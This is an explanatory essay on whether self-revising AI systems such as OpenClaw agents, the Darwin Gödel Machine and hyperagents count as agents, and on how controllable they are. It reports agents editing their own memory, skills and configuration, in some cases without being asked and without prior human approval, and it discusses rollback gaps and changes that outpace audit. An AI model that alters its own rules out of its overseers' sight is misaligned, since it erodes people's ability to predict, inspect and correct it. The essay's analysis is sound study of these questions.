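# Does an AI system that revises itself count as an agent, and is it harder to control?

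## How an AI system can revise itself

In its simplest use, a large language model takes in a text, computes one reply and keeps nothing afterwards. The reply depends on the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produced, and answering does not change them. A system that works this way is a single-pass model.

Many AI systems now run a model inside a scaffold, which is software that calls the model in a loop, feeds its earlier output back to it, and gives it tools and a place to keep files. Such a system has persistent state, meaning information that carries over from one step or session to the next and affects what the system does. Some of these systems can also change that state by rewriting their plans, their notes, the instructions they start from, their own program code and, in a few research systems, their weights. Self-revision is any such change that is caused by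 a system's own outputs and affects its later behaviour.

People often confuse two questions about these systems. The first is whether a system that rewrites itself is an agent, meaning something that acts as a person does, or only a more complicated mechanism. The second is how controllable it is, meaning how well people can predict its behaviour from tests, notice when it changes, and correct or undo the change. The answer to one question does not determine the answer to the other. A program that reset its own parameters at random every night would be very hard to predict, but hardly anyone would call it an agent for that reason. A clerk who has kept the same routine for thirty years is certainly an agent and is easy to predict.

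*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as any computable program, which would include the program in a pocket calculator. This engineering definition is reasonable for a computer science paper, but it doesn't help answer whether a system that revises itself is an agent in the philosophical sense.

### State, action and update

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, a paper on the governance of self-modifying systems, offers a compact notation. Let $x_t$ be the full state of the system at step $t$: its instructions, memory, code and weights taken together. Let $u_t$ be the task or question that arrives at that step, $a_t$ the action the system takes, and $e_t$ the feedback that comes back from the surroundings, such as an error message. Two rules then describe the system:

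$$a_t \sim \pi_t(\cdot \mid u_t, x_t)$$

$$x_{t+1} = M(x_t, u_t, e_t, a_t)$$

Under the first rule, the system draws its action from a probability distribution that depends on the input and the current state. The second rule produces the next state. $M$ stands for everything that can change the state: the scaffold, the memory system, and any training that happens while the system runs.

In a single-pass model, $M$ does nothing, so $x_{t+1} = x_t$ at every step. In a self-revising system, the next state depends on $a_t$, so a different action would have produced a different system. This dependence distinguishes self-revision from ordinary maintenance. If a company installs new weights overnight, $x$ also changes, but it would have changed in the same way regardless of what the system did that day.

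The symbol $\pi$ stands for a policy, which in the full sense is a rule that gives an action for every possible history of inputs and actions. Tallam's $\pi_t$ is narrower, since it covers only what the system would do at step $t$ in its current state. Someone who tests a system before release therefore examines $\pi_0$, but the system's behavior at step 1,000 also depends on $M$ and on everything that has happened in between.

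### What a system can revise

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) classifies self-evolving agents by what changes, when, how and where. What changes ranges from a few lines of working notes to the model's weights. Several examples below come from OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to a person's messaging apps, files and calendar and keeps it running on their own computer. OpenClaw had more than 200,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by February 2026, and its public documentation describes in detail what the model may change.

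A plan is the most short-lived of the things an AI system can revise. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) ran the coding tool Claude Code in sessions of up to 30 minutes. In each session, the model reads a log of earlier work, picks one change to a program, tests it against a scorer and records the result. The researchers set this procedure, but the model makes the plan within it and can revise that plan as often as time allows. Only the code and notes it has committed to the repository carry over to the next session. A person can read what the model writes as it works if the scaffold keeps a log.

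Stored memory outlasts the session and remains until someone, or the system, deletes or rewrites it. In Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* (2026), a user reports that an OpenClaw agent kept repeating itself while working on a faulty script. The user suggested that it take notes on what it had already tried. The agent saved this suggestion as a memory and mostly took notes from then on. OpenClaw's *Dreaming* describes a background process that moves material from short-term records into long-term memory, and OpenClaw stores the previous version of the memory file before a rewrite. Anyone with access can read the file, but as Tallam points out, reading what the system stored does not show how strongly it will influence later decisions. Designers decide whether the system has a memory and when the model reads it, while the model determines most of its contents.

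The self-description file goes further, because it sets out who the system is and how it should behave, and the system reads it at the start of each session. In OpenClaw this is SOUL.md. It sits in a folder, the workspace, with several other plain text files, which OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists:

| File | What it holds | When it comes into use |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Operating rules, including how to use memory | Every session |
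| SOUL.md | Persona, tone and boundaries | Every session |
| IDENTITY.md | The agent's name and emoji | Written during first-run setup |
| USER.md | The user's preferences and current projects | Every session, up to 4,000 characters |
| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts and decisions | Main private session only |
| memory/ | One log file per day | Today's and yesterday's, at session start |

OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* ends with the line "This file is yours to evolve" and includes an instruction to tell the user about any change. An edit persists until someone reverses it, and a person can compare the old and new text line by line. Hermes, an agent from another developer, also uses a SOUL.md. Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* explains that edits to it take effect only after a restart, because the scaffold assembles the model's instructions when a session begins. Designers can also lock the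 file. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers put thirteen OpenClaw agents on a social network for AI agents without permission to edit their own SOUL.md files, hoping to prevent the personality drift seen in an earlier case.

An AI system can also revise its tools and workflow. OpenClaw agents write "learned skills", step-by-step procedures for tasks likely to come up again. According to OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop*, the agent saves a skill after difficult work with many steps and corrects one that has misled it. Changes apply immediately, but the program first saves the previous version. It keeps the newest ten versions of each skill, so a person can read the history and reverse a change. Skills unused for 30 days go into an archive. Once a day, the model shortens one oversized skill, and a separate model call checks that no rule was lost.

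Rollback means restoring some or all of a system's persistent state to an earlier version. It can be complicated even with version histories, because parts of that state are stored in different places. OpenClaw recommends keeping the workspace under Git, a tool that records successive versions of files, which makes it easy to roll back SOUL.md or a memory file. But learned skills and conversation transcripts are stored outside the workspace by default, so restoring last month's workspace brings back the old SOUL.md and leaves the current skills in place.

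A system may also revise the program that runs it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system from 2025, starts with a single coding agent that produces modified copies of its own code. The designers chose to make the code editable, and the model writes the edits. The system tests each copy on programming tasks and keeps the successful ones in an archive, from which it picks the parents of further copies, so a change can persist through many generations. Programmers can read the source code, but Zhang and colleagues warn that such systems could come to change faster than people can audit them.

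The deepest form of self-revision changes the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues cite several systems that update their weights on data they have generated themselves. In one, by Zweiger and colleagues (2025), a language model writes its own training material, and a fine-tuning step then alters the weights. The change lasts until someone reloads a saved copy. People can't tell what changed by reading the weights, so they have to infer it from the model's behaviour. New weights change how the model interprets its instructions, which Tallam contrasts with editing the self-description in SOUL.md, where only the instructions change. A model with access only to text files cannot retrain itself, so designers have to add this ability deliberately. None of the OpenClaw mechanisms described above changes the weights, and neither does the loop that Liang and colleagues built.

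### Revision on request and revision without one

Some self-revision happens because a person asked for it and some does not, but the distinction is not always clear. This is because every revision involves deciding that something should change and deciding what the change should be, and different parties can make these decisions.

In some cases, the user decides both whether an AI system revises itself and what it changes. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* provides a message for users to send that tells the agent to make eight specific changes to SOUL.md, such as adding stronger opinions, shorter answers and permission to swear. The model decides little beyond the wording. The "/learn" command leaves more for the model to decide. The user asks for a lesson from the current conversation, and the model works out what the lesson is, or finds that there isn't one.

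Standing instructions give the agent even more discretion. OpenClaw's *Default AGENTS.md* tells the agent to keep SOUL.md current, without saying when or how. The Hugging Face user found that SOUL.md was still mostly the stock text, plus a short section of things the agent had learned. USER.md contained a "strategic decision filter" that the user had never dictated. When asked why it had not changed more of SOUL.md, the agent replied that it had not yet had enough experience to rewrite the foundations. The model generated this explanation in response to the question, so it is weak evidence that the agent had considered its lack of experience beforehand.

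Other revisions start on a timer or a counter. OpenClaw's *Self-learning* describes a review that the program queues once a conversation reaches ten model iterations, and normally starts after 30 seconds of quiet. The program sends the model a copy of the conversation with an instruction to look for a reusable lesson. During the review, the model can use only the skill-editing tool and can make at most one change. Most reviews change nothing. A counter in the designers' code starts the process without a user's request, and the model decides only whether anything is worth saving and what to write.

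The closest thing to unprompted revision comes from Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University. Its page *OpenClaw AI Agents* reports that the lab's agents set up their own email system and documented it so that the information would survive a restart. After a restart wiped out some browser components, they wrote a startup script to prevent a recurrence. They also repaired a crashed email connection and updated their own configuration at three in the morning, without being asked. The page is a cheerful introduction rather than a study, and the agents seem to have written part of it. The scaffold also starts these agents roughly every half hour and prompts them to do maintenance, and their operating files contain rules about keeping records. The agents therefore acted without a specific request, but under a general instruction to do maintenance.

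All of these cases have a designer's instruction or trigger somewhere behind them, but they differ in how much the model is left to decide. The cases most relevant to agency are those in which the model decides both when to make a change and what to change. For controllability, it matters more whether a person sees the change before it takes effect, and OpenClaw has reversed its defaults on this. In an earlier version of OpenClaw's *Self-learning*, the feature was off by default, and even when a user turned it on, every new procedure needed a person's approval before taking effect. In the current version, the feature is on by default and applies changes immediately, with an undo button. Notices appear in OpenClaw's control panel but are off by default in messaging apps, so a person who uses the agent only through WhatsApp may never see one. Users can still choose a mode that saves drafts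 for review.

### From Reflexion to Hyperagents

Two methods from 2023 set the pattern for revision in words. In Self-Refine, a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft and rewrites it. In Reflexion, a model comments on a failed attempt and keeps the comment for the next try. Neither method changes the model's weights. The idea of a program that rewrites its own code is older. Liang and colleagues trace this line of work to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003 that changes its code only after it has found a proof that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are out of reach for practical systems, and the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 replaced them with tests of how well each modified copy performs.

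The Darwin Gödel Machine does not revise the procedure that produces the instruction for each modification. This procedure reads the test results and the current code, and it stays as the designers wrote it. This works well enough when the task is programming, because an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at editing itself. It works much less well for other tasks. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that gets better at writing poetry, which would not make it better at modifying its own code.

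A hyperagent removes the restriction. It is a single editable program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies the program, including itself. In the notation above, $x$ now includes part of $M$, so a change at one step can alter how the system makes its next change.

Zhang and colleagues ran this system five times, for 100 rounds each, on two tasks at once: predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, and writing the reward function from which a simulated four-legged robot learns to move. The median score on unseen paper-review tasks rose from 0.0 to 0.710, and on the robot task from 0.060 to 0.372. When the researchers froze the meta agent and let only the rest of the system evolve, the scores were 0.0 and 0.213. Part of the early gain on paper review came from learning to give answers in the required format, which the initial program had failed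 to do. A Darwin Gödel Machine whose fixed procedure the researchers had adapted by hand to each task scored 0.590 and 0.348, which is not significantly worse than the full system.

A transfer experiment is better evidence that the editing procedure itself had improved. The researchers took evolved meta agents from the first two tasks, held them fixed, and gave them 50 rounds to improve a new task agent at the unrelated job of grading solutions to mathematics olympiad problems. The median gain was 0.620, compared with 0.0 for the original meta agent under the same conditions. The evolved versions had acquired useful components, including a tracker that compared scores across generations and a memory that stored hypotheses about why earlier changes had failed, neither of which the designers had supplied. This is perhaps the paper's most interesting detail for controllability, since a system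 that can edit its own code can give itself a new kind of persistent state, which its monitors then have to find.

The hyperagent still cannot change its underlying language model's weights, the tasks or the scoring. In the main experiments it also cannot change the rule that selects which variants reproduce, although the researchers report preliminary trials in which it does. Zhang and colleagues regard the fixed scoring and selection as a limitation that future work might remove, but they also give safety as one reason for keeping them fixed. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a September 2026 survey of the wider field, Wu and colleagues concluded that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but that no study had yet established unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

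## The view that changing one's own rules makes a system an agent

A hyperagent can rewrite the procedure it uses to rewrite itself. Some philosophers think this kind of ability separates agents from mere mechanisms. They reason that a device with fixed rules only carries out what its maker put into it, while a system that changes its rules because of what has happened to it behaves in ways that are partly its own doing. Engineers often work with a similar idea. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes agents as autonomous software systems that act in an environment, and adds that they should adapt to new information to achieve their goals better.

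Supporters of this view disagree about how much a system must be able to change. Some require only that its rules change with experience. Others also require it to form new goals from its own history, or to produce and maintain itself, which is far more demanding.

### Three criteria for agency

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, proposed the least demanding version. They wanted a concept of agent that would cover people, animals, companies and software without first settling which of these have minds. They begin with a person who has some effect on the surroundings, and point out that this description fits an earthquake equally well. To exclude earthquakes, they add three criteria:

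- *Interactivity*: the system responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- *Autonomy*: the system can also change its state without a stimulus.
- *Adaptability*: the system can change the "transition rules" by which it changes state.

Autonomy in this sense requires much less than it does in ordinary speech, since a program with an internal timer can have it. Whether a system counts as an agent therefore depends mostly on adaptability. One of their examples is a hospital thermostat that monitors the patients' well-being as well as the room temperature. If it only turns the heating up or down in response to those readings, it is interactive but neither autonomous nor adaptive. A futuristic version that was autonomous and could also regulate its own criteria for operation would be an agent. A company is an agent too, because it can revise its decision-making strategies.

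A single-pass model fails this test because its state is the same after each reply as it was before. An OpenClaw agent seems to pass because it exchanges messages with its user, reorganises its memory in the background without waiting for a message, and edits the skills and instructions that shape how it handles the next task. The criteria require only the ability to change, so a clerk who has kept the same routine for thirty years also passes.

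### How the verdict depends on what an observer can see

Floridi and Sanders think that whether a system is an agent depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features someone chooses to observe, each with a range of possible values. For example, a mechanic and an insurer can both describe the same car correctly using different features.

Their main example is a machine that learns noughts and crosses. Michie (1963), in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, described how he built it from matchboxes and coloured beads. Each of the roughly 300 positions the machine can face has its own matchbox, and each colour of bead in the box stands for a legal move. To make a move, the operator finds the right box and draws a bead at random. If the box holds $n_i$ beads for move $i$, the probability of that move is

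$$p_i = \frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j}$$

After the game, the operator adjusts every box the machine used, removing one bead of the colour played for a loss, adding one for a draw, and adding three for a win. Suppose the opening box holds four beads each for the centre, a corner and a side, so that each move has a probability of 4/12, or 33%. If the machine opens in the centre and wins, the probability of opening there next time rises to 7/15, or 47%. If it loses, the probability falls to 3/11, or 27%. After enough games, the machine no longer makes losing moves.

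At every level that Floridi and Sanders consider, the machine is interactive and autonomous, so the verdict depends on adaptability alone:

| What the observer sees | Does the rule for choosing moves seem to change? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The board during a single game | No, since there are no other games to compare | Not an agent |
| Many games and their results | Yes, the machine plays better over time | Agent |
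| The boxes, the beads and the operating manual | No, the manual stays the same and only the bead counts change | Not an agent |

Someone who can see all of a program's code and data finds one fixed rule working on changing data, and any computer program can be described this way. Floridi and Sanders accept this but deny that it makes agency arbitrary, because people can compare levels of abstraction and judge which one suits a given purpose. Users of commercial software normally cannot see the code, so the appropriate level for them is one that hides it, and at that level software that learns is an agent.

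This defence is weaker for some current systems. Someone who uses an OpenClaw agent only through WhatsApp might notice that it handles their requests differently from last month. At this level the system's rules have changed, so it is an agent. If they then open the workspace on a laptop and compare the old and new versions of SOUL.md and the skill files, they see a model with fixed weights reading different text. By the reasoning in the last row of the table, the system is no longer an agent. The user is free to look at the files, so there is no obvious reason to prefer the level that hides them. A system that edits its own weights is harder to classify. Looking at the weights doesn't reveal what it will do, so in practice people will keep describing it at a level where its rules appear to change.

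*Levels of Abstraction and Morality* (2012), a critical chapter on this work, argues that no level of abstraction is natural and that the examples are particularly problematic. If that is right, the criteria can still help people choose a useful description of a system, but they are a poor basis for claiming that self-revision turns it into a different kind of thing, because whether a system has revised its rules depends on the level of abstraction the observer chooses.

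### The spam filter objection

A spam filter that retrains itself whenever its user moves a message out of the junk folder satisfies Floridi and Sanders's criteria for agency. One of their own examples is an email filter that learns its user's preferences, which they call an agent at the level of description that shows the mail going in and out but hides the algorithm. Many people would take this as proof that the criteria are too weak, but Floridi and Sanders reply that calling something an agent in this sense implies nothing about intentions or free will. Floridi still separates agency from intelligence. The lecture announced in Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent* presents AI as a new kind of agency that gets results without any understanding.

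Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, argue instead that agency comes in degrees. They list seven capacities: representing the environment, having goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning from feedback, and doing all of this more or less independently. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room and turns itself on when the floor is dusty has several of these to a small degree, and Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that it is a low-level agent. The spam filter has fewer, since it learns but doesn't plan. It is close to an image classifier, which they note people don't usually call an agent because it only predicts and categorises.

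This seems a better answer than Floridi and Sanders's, but it gives self-revision a smaller role. Chai and Railton regard learning as central to agency. They hold that agency inherently involves continual adjustment to the gap between expected and actual results, and that natural agents revise even their ultimate goals. But learning is one of seven capacities in their account. A system that becomes able to revise itself gains a higher degree of agency, on their view, but it may already have been an agent to some degree.

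More change may not always mean more agency. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes to measure agency by preference rigidity, goal persistence and independent operation. A system scores higher on the first two by staying the same. A filter that changed with every correction would score low on preference rigidity. Most people would also consider someone less of an agent if they took up new aims after every conversation.

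The view also faces a difficulty when a system loses the ability to change itself. If an OpenClaw agent has been running for a year and its owner makes all of its files read-only, it will handle the next request just as it would have otherwise, but it will have lost most of its adaptability. On Floridi and Sanders's view, it may have stopped being an agent because the owner changed a file permission. They could reply that agency is a capacity that only shows over a longer period, much as a person can be musical while asleep. That is a fair reply, but it means that the criterion is little help in deciding whether what the system is doing right now is an action.

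### A history that shapes new goals

In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) want a threshold for agency rather than a scale, because people treat agents differently from tools. We rely on machines, but we don't expect them to care about our well-being. They want the threshold to include humans and higher animals without presupposing life or consciousness.

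They start from the idea that some things are up to an agent. It can be up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. What is up to an agent depends on its accessible history (what it has learned and achieved as an individual), its adaptive repertoire (the ways it can interact with its surroundings, including new ones it picks up), and its external environment. These factors shape what the agent does, and its actions change them in turn. In an AI system, history and repertoire would both be part of the persistent state $x$, so the model requires something very close to self-revision.

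On this view, every autonomous system has goals that its designer or evolution gave it, but an agent must also develop new goals while pursuing them. A capuchin monkey looking for food learns from other monkeys to crack things open with a stone, and may then start cracking open any object it finds. The spam filter doesn't meet this requirement because it never develops a new goal, however much it learns about its user's mail.

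Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil apply this model to two systems from 2023. Coscientist, built by Boiko and colleagues, connects the language model GPT-4 to four modules that let it search the web, read documentation, run code and operate laboratory equipment. When asked for a particular chemical reaction, it designs and carries out the experiment. Under this model, Coscientist isn't an agent, because its repertoire stays fixed at the four modules and it returns to its initial state after each experiment, so it has no history of its own.

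The other system is a simulated town by Park and colleagues, in which a language model controls each character. Each character starts with a "seed memory", a paragraph about its occupation, personality and relationships. The scaffold adds everything the character does to a growing record, retrieves the relevant parts before each new action, and occasionally has the model summarise recent events in a reflection such as "I like music". In one run, the researchers prompted a character to organise a Valentine's party. She invited nine others, three of whom invited more, and those who accepted changed their plans for the day. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think there is a case for calling these characters genuine agents within the simulation, although Park and colleagues claim only that the characters are believable. The characters sometimes retrieved the wrong memory or embellished what they knew.

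They propose combining the two designs. They argue that a system should count as a potential artificial agent if it has Coscientist's access to the real world, a lasting memory like that of the simulated characters, and the ability to write new modules for itself. They expected someone to build such a system soon.

OpenClaw, with its stored memory and self-written skills, comes close to this description, but it is less clear whether it forms new goals. When the agents at Bau Lab wrote themselves a startup script, they arguably took up a new aim while pursuing an old one, as the monkey does. But their general instruction to do maintenance may already have covered the script. The model sets no threshold for how different a new goal must be from the given ones, and if a small difference is enough, almost any subtask could qualify.

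Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also say that people can predict the range of things an agent of a certain type is likely to do, but not exactly what a particular agent will do, because each has had different experiences. They suggest using the seed memory to teach an artificial agent the proper rules of conduct, but warn that too much instruction could stunt its development as an individual. They also ask whether it would be wiser to build only self-driven tools with fail-safes instead of such agents.

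### Agents that produce themselves

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, consider Floridi's concept of agency too liberal. They argue that a definition that treats any output as an action cannot distinguish a person who reaches for a bicycle, and so acts, from one whom the wind merely pushes towards it. They concede that it is hard to deny agency to language models under theories that explain the mind as drawing inferences from representations of the world. Their own approach is one of several that explain minds through the activity of bodies in their surroundings.

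They take their conditions from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, and explain them with a bacterium that swims towards sugar:

- *Individuality*: the system produces or at least sustains itself, and so distinguishes itself from its surroundings. The bacterium's metabolism builds its own parts, including the membrane around them.
- *Normativity*: some things are good or bad for the system itself, because its survival depends on them. Sugar keeps the bacterium going and poison breaks it down.
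- *Interactional asymmetry*: the system is the source of its behaviour. A hospital patient benefits from a nurse's care, but that care is not the patient's own action.

The conditions don't require a living organism. Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a person is also a network of habits that sustains itself through what the person does: "We shape ourselves as behaving systems by acting." Self-revision matters much more here than it does for Floridi and Sanders, because an agent's activity makes and maintains the agent. In the later article *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) again grounds agency in self-maintaining systems far from equilibrium, meaning that they fall apart unless they keep working to stay together.

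A language model fails the individuality condition because people build it and keep it running, and because answering a question doesn't change it. Barandiaran and Almendros write that it is not the product of its own activity and is "not even directly affected by it". It fails the normativity condition because engineers set its goals through an external measure of error, and nothing is at stake for the model if it does badly. As evidence, Barandiaran and Almendros mention that models can often identify their own mistakes when asked but don't notice them otherwise. A language model partly meets the asymmetry condition. A prompt starts it, but each word it produces becomes input for the next, and a scaffold extends this process.

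They compare the model to Leonard Shelby, the main character of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to regain the agency he has lost. Their conditions imply that notes can restore Shelby's agency but cannot give agency to a language model, because Shelby always had a living body and things that mattered to him, and his notes only reconnect him with these.

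### Whether editable memory or weights would be enough

The complaint that a language model is unaffected by its own activity no longer holds for a system with editable memory. What an OpenClaw agent writes to its memory changes how it later acts. When a model trains on material it has written, as in the system by Zweiger and colleagues, its weights also become partly a product of its own activity.

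Individuality requires more than self-revision. People still supply the hardware, electricity and original training, and self-revision maintains none of them. The system's boundaries are also unclear. The system could be the weights, which thousands of other users share, or one folder of files, or both together with the scaffold. *Position* (2025) argues that language model agents are not normal agents. It holds that neither weights nor added memory gives such a system the stable basis expected of an agent, and that memory does not settle its identity or boundaries.

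The idea of a network of habits makes a more promising case for agency. OpenClaw archives unused skills, so a skill, like a habit, stays active only if the agent keeps using it. But the developers chose this rule, and the agent would keep running if it lost every skill, whereas a person who lost every habit could hardly function. Editable memory therefore meets only the weaker half of the condition, which is that a system is affected by its own activity. Editable weights come somewhat closer to meeting the stronger half but still fall short.

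Normativity is the hardest condition for these systems to meet. An agent that edits SOUL.md can write new standards for itself and may follow them. But it would continue to exist even if it ignored them, so they are not norms that arise from the system's own needs, in Barandiaran's sense. Editing weights doesn't meet the condition either as long as people choose what counts as an improvement, and even hyperagents cannot change how they are scored.

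One piece of evidence for this part of the argument, that models never catch an error unprompted, now looks doubtful. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves note that newer "reasoning" models have self-evaluation built in. These models still don't meet the normativity condition, because it concerns what is at stake for a system and not how well it spots mistakes. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), which applies the same three conditions to an autonomous agent on a public blockchain, addresses normativity only through an economic precondition, that a certain quantity must stay above zero. A system that had to earn the money for its own computing, and would stop running if it failed, would at least have something to lose. But that stake would come from its financial position, and an AI system could be in that position without being able to revise itself.

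Self-revising systems come closest to meeting the condition of interactional asymmetry. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) reports that memory and loops of reflection can lead a model to act on its own initiative, and Barandiaran and Almendros allow that a model in a suitable scaffold can partly escape its reactive nature "by rewriting the landscape they roll through". A system that changes its own instructions helps determine how it will respond to the next prompt. In OpenClaw, though, a timer or counter in the designers' code often starts the process. For Barandiaran, asymmetry means regulating one's behaviour by one's own norms, so a system without such norms can never meet the condition fully.

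By these conditions, today's forms of self-revision are not sufficient for agency. Critics may reply that the conditions describe life rather than agency, and that a system could act for reasons without keeping itself alive. Barandiaran and Almendros leave open the possibility of genuinely digital agency. They also suggest that its absence may be an intended safety feature, because a system that could create its own norms might either adopt its users' commands as its own or revolt against them.

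### Who answers for a system that changes its own rules

If changing its own rules makes a system an agent, its designers might seem to lose responsibility for what it does. Floridi and Sanders avoid part of this problem by separating the source of a good or bad action from whoever deserves praise or blame for it. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a missing person is the source of a good action, although nobody holds dogs morally responsible. Similarly, people could modify, disconnect or delete a harmful program without blaming it. But Floridi and Sanders also argue that software's actions often cannot be traced back to particular people, because large teams build it from existing components and some of it changes after release.

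Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, ask whether a program that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. They imagine a program controlled by a table that is unmodifiable, modifiable or fully modifiable. A user sees only the program's behaviour, but the designer can see the table. If the table is unmodifiable, the designer can see how the program differs from a human being. The authors conclude that such a program is not a moral agent and that the designer is fully responsible for it. They hold that the designer retains strong moral responsibility even if the program has a fully modifiable table, can learn, has something like intentions, and satisfies all of Floridi and Sanders's conditions.

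Their conclusion is plausible for current systems, since someone had to decide to make the table modifiable. OpenClaw's developers don't write the skills that an agent saves, but they determine when a review starts and whether a change needs approval by default. A developer who lets changes take effect without approval can foresee that some will be bad, even without knowing which. Even when developers bear strong responsibility, a user who tells an agent to rewrite its own boundaries surely shares it.

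The designer's responsibility also doesn't depend on whether the system is an agent, just as an employer can be responsible for what an employee does. In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) argue that agency is a status that arises in social interaction and can vary with the observer, rather than a property inside a system. They warn that persuading the public that AI models are "agentic" can shift blame from the companies that develop them to the models.

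## The view that agency needs endorsed and stable plans

Suppose two people give up smoking. One decided it was a bad habit and worked for months to stop, while the other lost the craving after a stroke. Both now behave by a different rule, so the two changes are equivalent under Floridi and Sanders's adaptability criterion. Many philosophers would say only the first person has done something. On their view, the ability to change oneself adds little to agency unless the change comes about in the right way.

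Harry Frankfurt and Michael Bratman gave the best-known accounts of endorsement and stable planning. Frankfurt thought that people must want to be moved by the desires that move them. Bratman thought that they must be able to form a plan and then mostly keep it unchanged. Neither denied that simpler creatures act. Frankfurt was describing persons and Bratman was describing planning agents, so a system that doesn't meet their standards may still be a simpler kind of agent.

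### Desires about desires

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Frankfurt distinguishes desires to do something (first-order) from desires to have or lack a desire (second-order). Sider's *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* defines an agent's will as the desire that succeeds in producing action, and a second-order volition as a wish for a particular desire to be one's will. Frankfurt gives the example of a doctor who wants to feel a craving for a drug to understand addicted patients. The doctor has a second-order desire but no second-order volition, because the doctor doesn't want to act on the craving.

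Frankfurt calls a creature with no second-order volitions a wanton. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain the idea with two addicts. The unwilling addict wants not to want the drug, but the craving is too strong. The wanton addict may also have conflicting desires, but doesn't care which one they act on. A wanton can still reason well about how to get what it wants. One objection in the notes is that it seems a bit stipulative to say that an adult human being without second-order volitions isn't a person.

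A system can therefore revise itself extensively and remain a wanton. A hyperagent edits its code, and even its editing procedure, to raise a score, but it cannot evaluate whether the score is worth raising. An OpenClaw agent that corrects a faulty skill has found a better way to do a task without judging what should motivate it to act.

Frankfurt also explains when a change is a person's own. In a passage reproduced on a Pomona College course page, he writes that people exercise freedom of the will by bringing their will into line with their second-order volitions. Someone whose will matches those volitions by "only a happy chance" lacks this freedom. Suppose SOUL.md describes an OpenClaw agent as patient, but its replies are curt. If the agent notices this and rewrites its skills to become more patient, the change at least has the structure Frankfurt describes. If its owner instead switches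 to a language model that happens to be more patient, the agent behaves just as well, but it matches the description only by chance.

This comparison assumes that the agent has desires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents have beliefs and desires on a wide range of philosophical accounts, partly because these are stored in plain English and the agents' behaviour depends on them. That would give these systems first-order desires, but endorsement requires more. A line in SOUL.md such as "I want to be less eager to please" reads like a second-order volition, but the model may have written it because such files usually contain lines like that. *Frankfurt's concept of identification* (Chen, 2024) describes identifying with a desire as forming a second-order volition, endorsing the desire and acting on it. By that standard, the line counts as identification only if it affects what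 the agent does when a user wants flattery.

### What endorses the endorser

A second-order volition is itself a desire, and a person can be indifferent to it or want to be rid of it. If a first-order desire needs endorsement to be truly the person's own, the second-order volition seems to need endorsement from a third-order one, and so on without end. Gary Watson made a related objection in 1975, asking why desires about desires should have special authority when they are only more desires.

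Frankfurt's first answer was that a person can make a "decisive commitment" to a desire, after which no further questions arise. Watson objected that this doesn't help if it only means that nobody may go on to higher-order desires, and Peeters takes up this objection in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. In 1987, Frankfurt compared the commitment to checking a sum. Someone who adds up figures twice and gets the same total could keep checking forever, but they can reasonably stop once they are confident that another check would give the same result. Similarly, a commitment is decisive if the person makes it without reservation and expects that more reflection wouldn't change it. In 1992, he added that the person must be satisfied with the desire, meaning they have no tendency to change it after considering their own condition.

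Peeters thinks that these replies stop the regress but don't give sufficient grounds for personhood. Scanlon thinks that the subject of Frankfurt's articles changed over 25 years, from what makes a desire someone's own for the purposes of moral appraisal to an ideal of psychic health. Both criticisms seem fair. A person can be free of inner conflict because they have thought carefully or because they have stopped caring, and it is hard to tell these cases apart without already knowing what endorsement is.

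The comparison with arithmetic is also weaker for a language model. A column of figures has a correct total, whoever adds it up. If a model reviews its own edit twice with the same weights and files and reaches the same verdict, that mostly shows that the model is consistent.

In an AI system, the chain of standards does end. An OpenClaw agent may judge a new skill by the values set out in SOUL.md, and it interprets SOUL.md through fixed weights that nothing in the system evaluates. The chain stops there because the designers gave the agent no way to change its weights. This ends the regress in practice, but it doesn't show that the final verdict is the agent's own.

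### Plans that resist reconsideration

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman argues that to do complicated things, agents with limited time and knowledge need intentions as well as beliefs and desires. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani gives the example of someone who plans a trip to New York to see a musical. After buying train tickets and booking a hotel, this person learns that a favourite artist is playing near home.

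A mere desire to see the musical would compete with the desire to see the concert. An intention to see the musical raises further problems to solve, such as where to stay, and rules out incompatible options, so the traveller doesn't have to weigh everything else they could do that weekend. It also persists. According to a review of Bratman's later book *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, an agent that has adopted a plan needs a special reason to give it up.

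Cariani separates reconsidering a plan from revising it. The traveller may reconsider when the concert is announced and still decide to go to New York. Bratman thinks that agents usually decide by habit whether to reconsider, and that this is rational if the habit is reasonable to have. The decision also has to be quick, because if it took as much effort as deliberating, the agent might as well deliberate.

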